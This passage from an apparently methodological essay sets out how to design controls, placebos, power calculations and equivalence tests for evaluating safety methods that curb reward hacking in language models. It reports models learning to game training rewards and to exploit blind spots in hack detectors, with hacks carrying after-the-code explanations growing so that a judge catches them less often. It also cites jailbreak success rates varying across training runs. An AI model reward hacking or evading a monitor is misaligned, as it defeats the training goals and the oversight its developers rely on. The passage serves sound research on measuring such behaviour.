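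Shuffling labels also cannot rule out every confound. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 100 requests with a mildly unkind premise. The model avoided answering 42 of them, typically by asking a clarifying question. A probe on the activations just before the response predicted this avoidance with 87% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%). Jalal-Kamali then shuffled the labels 200 times per layer and repeated the whole procedure, including tuning, for each shuffle. From layer 16 onwards, the real labels gave higher accuracy than all 200 shuffles.

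This rules out overfitting, but the probe might still have detected ambiguous prompts rather than anything about the model's upcoming response. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe on a one-billion-parameter model that had not written any of the responses. This probe reached 72%, so more than half of the large model's advantage over guessing could be obtained from the prompts alone.

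### Negative controls

Epidemiologists face a similar problem because they often cannot assign people to treatments at random. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) gives the example of air pollution and deaths. Today's pollution cannot cause yesterday's deaths. If the two are correlated, something else must link them, and it may also distort the correlation between pollution and later deaths.

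A variable used in this way is a negative control. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, trace the idea to laboratory scientists who leave out or neutralise a key ingredient. They explain that a negative control must meet two conditions: it has no causal link to the outcome or exposure under study, and it is subject to the same biases as the variable it replaces. A placebo for a safety method should therefore lack the supposedly active information but go through every other step. The random direction in the vampire experiment failed the second condition because it lay outside the adapter's subspace.

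Researchers often fail to justify their controls. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the biases of the real variable. They also warn that a control can show no effect because the study is too small or because two biases cancel out. They recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result.

Another test is a negative control, which measures something the mechanism should not change. If a method meant to prevent reward hacking also stops the model from learning a harmless habit that the same training encourages, the method may just be making the model learn less.

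The perfect-label arm serves as a positive control, like those Hunter and colleagues describe. When laboratories screen for compounds that stop bacterial growth, they include an antibiotic known to work. If it fails, they cannot trust the other results. Likewise, if perfect labels do not prevent hacking, the definition behind them may be too narrow, as Wong and colleagues' failures with perfect filtering showed.

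### Checking the placebo

A placebo has to change something without carrying the signal, and Jalal-Kamali checked both conditions. Removing the direction associated with avoiding an answer reduced avoidance from 21 to 9 of 50 requests, and from 23 to 5 of 50 when the two halves of the data swapped roles. Removing a random direction left avoidance at 19 and 23 of 50, although it altered 42 and 44 of the 50 texts. The random direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with the real direction, so it carried almost none of the signal.

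Still, altered text is weak evidence that the disturbance was large enough. If the model always picks its most likely next word, one changed word can alter everything after it. Removing one random direction out of 8,192 takes away only about 1% of an activation's length. A placebo that disturbs the model as much as removing the real direction does would be a better test.

A placebo can also have an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter model as it wrote stories and measured the share of events that changed relationships between characters. The table shows the change in that share, in percentage points, at the two highest steering strengths.

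| Direction added | Second-highest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Towards such events | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Away from such events | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random | −6.6 | −7.8 |

Compared with the random direction, the effects at the second-highest strength are +23.7 and −17.8 points. The chosen direction clearly matters, but about a quarter of the apparent 24.4-point fall might come simply from disturbing the model. Jung and colleagues used a single random direction with one sign, which they call a limited control, so it is unclear whether most disturbances reduce such events or this one happened to.

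The remedy is to compare the real ingredient with many placebos. If it beats all *m* of them, the p-value is 1/(*m* + 1), so a team needs at least 19 placebos to reach 0.05. This takes little compute when each placebo is a vector added to a finished model, but far more when each one needs its own training run.

### Varying the quality of the labels

A single detector shows how the full method compares with the equal-label filter at only one level of recall. The team can learn more by removing correct flags at random to lower recall, then comparing the two at each level.

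| What happens as recall falls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Hacking rises equally fast with both methods | the labels do most of the work |
| Hacking rises with the filter but stays low with the full method | the mechanism also covers unflagged hacks |
| The full method leads by the same amount throughout, even with perfect recall | its advantage has little to do with missing labels, and it may be damaging the model in general |
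| Hacking stays low even with shuffled flags | the information in the flags is unnecessary |

Precision needs a separate test, in which the team holds recall fixed, adds false flags, and measures performance on the intended task. If performance falls as fast with the full method as with the filter, the mechanism does not protect against false alarms.

Precision also changes during training even if the detector does not. If *b* is the share of answers that are hacks, *r* the recall and *f* the share of honest answers that the detector wrongly flags, then

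precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

With *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, precision is 49% when 5% of answers are hacks and 95% when half of them are. A team that varies precision should therefore set *f* directly and report how common hacks were.

To test for systematic blind spots, the team should also hide every flag for one kind of hack and compare the result with a run where flags are hidden at random, keeping overall recall the same. If hacking is worse when one kind is always missed, the model has probably learned to exploit the blind spot. A blind spot can also grow during training. When Wong and colleagues penalised hacks that a judge detected, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge caught these hacks less often.

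### How many answers and how many runs

Finding no hacks in a small test says little about the true rate. If a model hacks with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound, which is approximately

p = 3/n.

Thirty-two clean answers are compatible with a hacking rate as high as about 9%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 clean answers, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

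These bounds apply to one trained model. A claim about a method also has to cover the models that other training runs would produce, which can differ a lot. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the same model, data and settings gave harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82 with different random seeds.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured where such differences come from. They took models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets and gave each model the same safety training with two seeds, producing 150 models. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety training, succeeded. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, though all three estimates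 are rough. Most of the experiments in earlier sections start every run from the same pretrained model, so repeating them with new fine-tuning seeds captures only the variation due to the safety-training seed, the smallest of the three.

More prompts can't make up for too few runs. With *k* runs and *n* prompts per run, the variance of the average is

σ²_run/k + σ²_prompt/(kn).

Adding prompts reduces the error from sampling prompts, but not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores for a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points, which was more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe. With three runs, that variation alone gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, however many prompts the team uses. Some other measures, such as the language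 of the model's reasoning, hardly varied between seeds, so the number of runs a team needs depends on what it measures.

To detect a difference Δ between two arms with 90% power at the 5% level, each arm needs about

2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × σ²/Δ²

runs. With σ = 4.4, this is 17 runs per arm for a difference of 5 points and about 5 for a difference of 10.

When runs either hack heavily or hardly at all, counting the runs that fail is simpler. If all three runs fail in one arm and none of three fail in the other, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10, so three runs per arm can never reach 0.05. With ten runs per arm, zero failures against five gives p = 0.03, but zero against four gives p = 0.09. Three successful runs alone are compatible with a method that fails 63% of the time.

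### When the mechanism seems to add nothing

A non-significant difference between the filter and the full method does not show that they are equally good. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual way to test for that. Researchers choose the largest difference they would ignore, then test whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those bounds. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the bounds in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest.

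Suppose a team decides that the extra adapter is worth adding only if it lowers the hacking rate by more than 5 points. The filter's rate is 2 points higher than the full method's, and the standard deviation between runs is 4.4 points.

| Runs per arm | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5.7 to 9.7 | inconclusive |
| 10 | −1.4 to 5.4 | inconclusive |
| 20 | −0.3 to 4.3 | equivalent within 5 points |

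An ordinary test finds no significant difference in any row, but only the row with 20 runs justifies dropping the adapter. The 5-point bound is a judgment, and a team that cares about rare but serious hacks would need a much smaller one.

### Cost and complications

Running the method itself and the seven arms in the table ten times each takes 80 runs. At five hours per run, as in the small vampire experiment, that is 400 hours on one graphics card, and a large model would need far more. The team can start with the full method, no intervention and the two equal-label baselines, which takes half as many runs. If one of the baselines proves equivalent to the full method, there is little reason to run the rest. Teams that test different methods in the same environment can also share the runs that use no intervention, a filter or a penalty.

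Some mechanisms cannot run without labels. A router, for example, can run on shuffled flags, but that test doesn't show what the router would achieve alone. The team should therefore report how much the full method improves on the best simple use of the same labels.

Several mechanisms may also act at once, as the three explanations for GRAFT suggest, and removing one at a time can then mislead. Suppose the hacking rate is 60% with neither of two mechanisms and 10% with either one or both. Removing either one from the full method changes nothing, so a team might conclude that neither matters. To see their effect, the team also has to remove both together. Testing every combination of three mechanisms takes eight arms, so it may be better to test only the combinations for which the explanations predict different results.

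An active placebo complicates the comparison but leaves it usable. Hunter and colleagues note that scientists often expect a placebo to have some effect. To isolate the effect of caffeine, for example, they would compare coffee with decaffeinated coffee, which may itself raise blood pressure. The difference between the real ingredient and the placebo measures the effect specific to the real ingredient, and comparing the placebo with no intervention shows the placebo's own effect. If the placebo does as well as the real ingredient, the team should look for what the two have in common, which is how the vampire vector led wassname to the teacher's injected answers.
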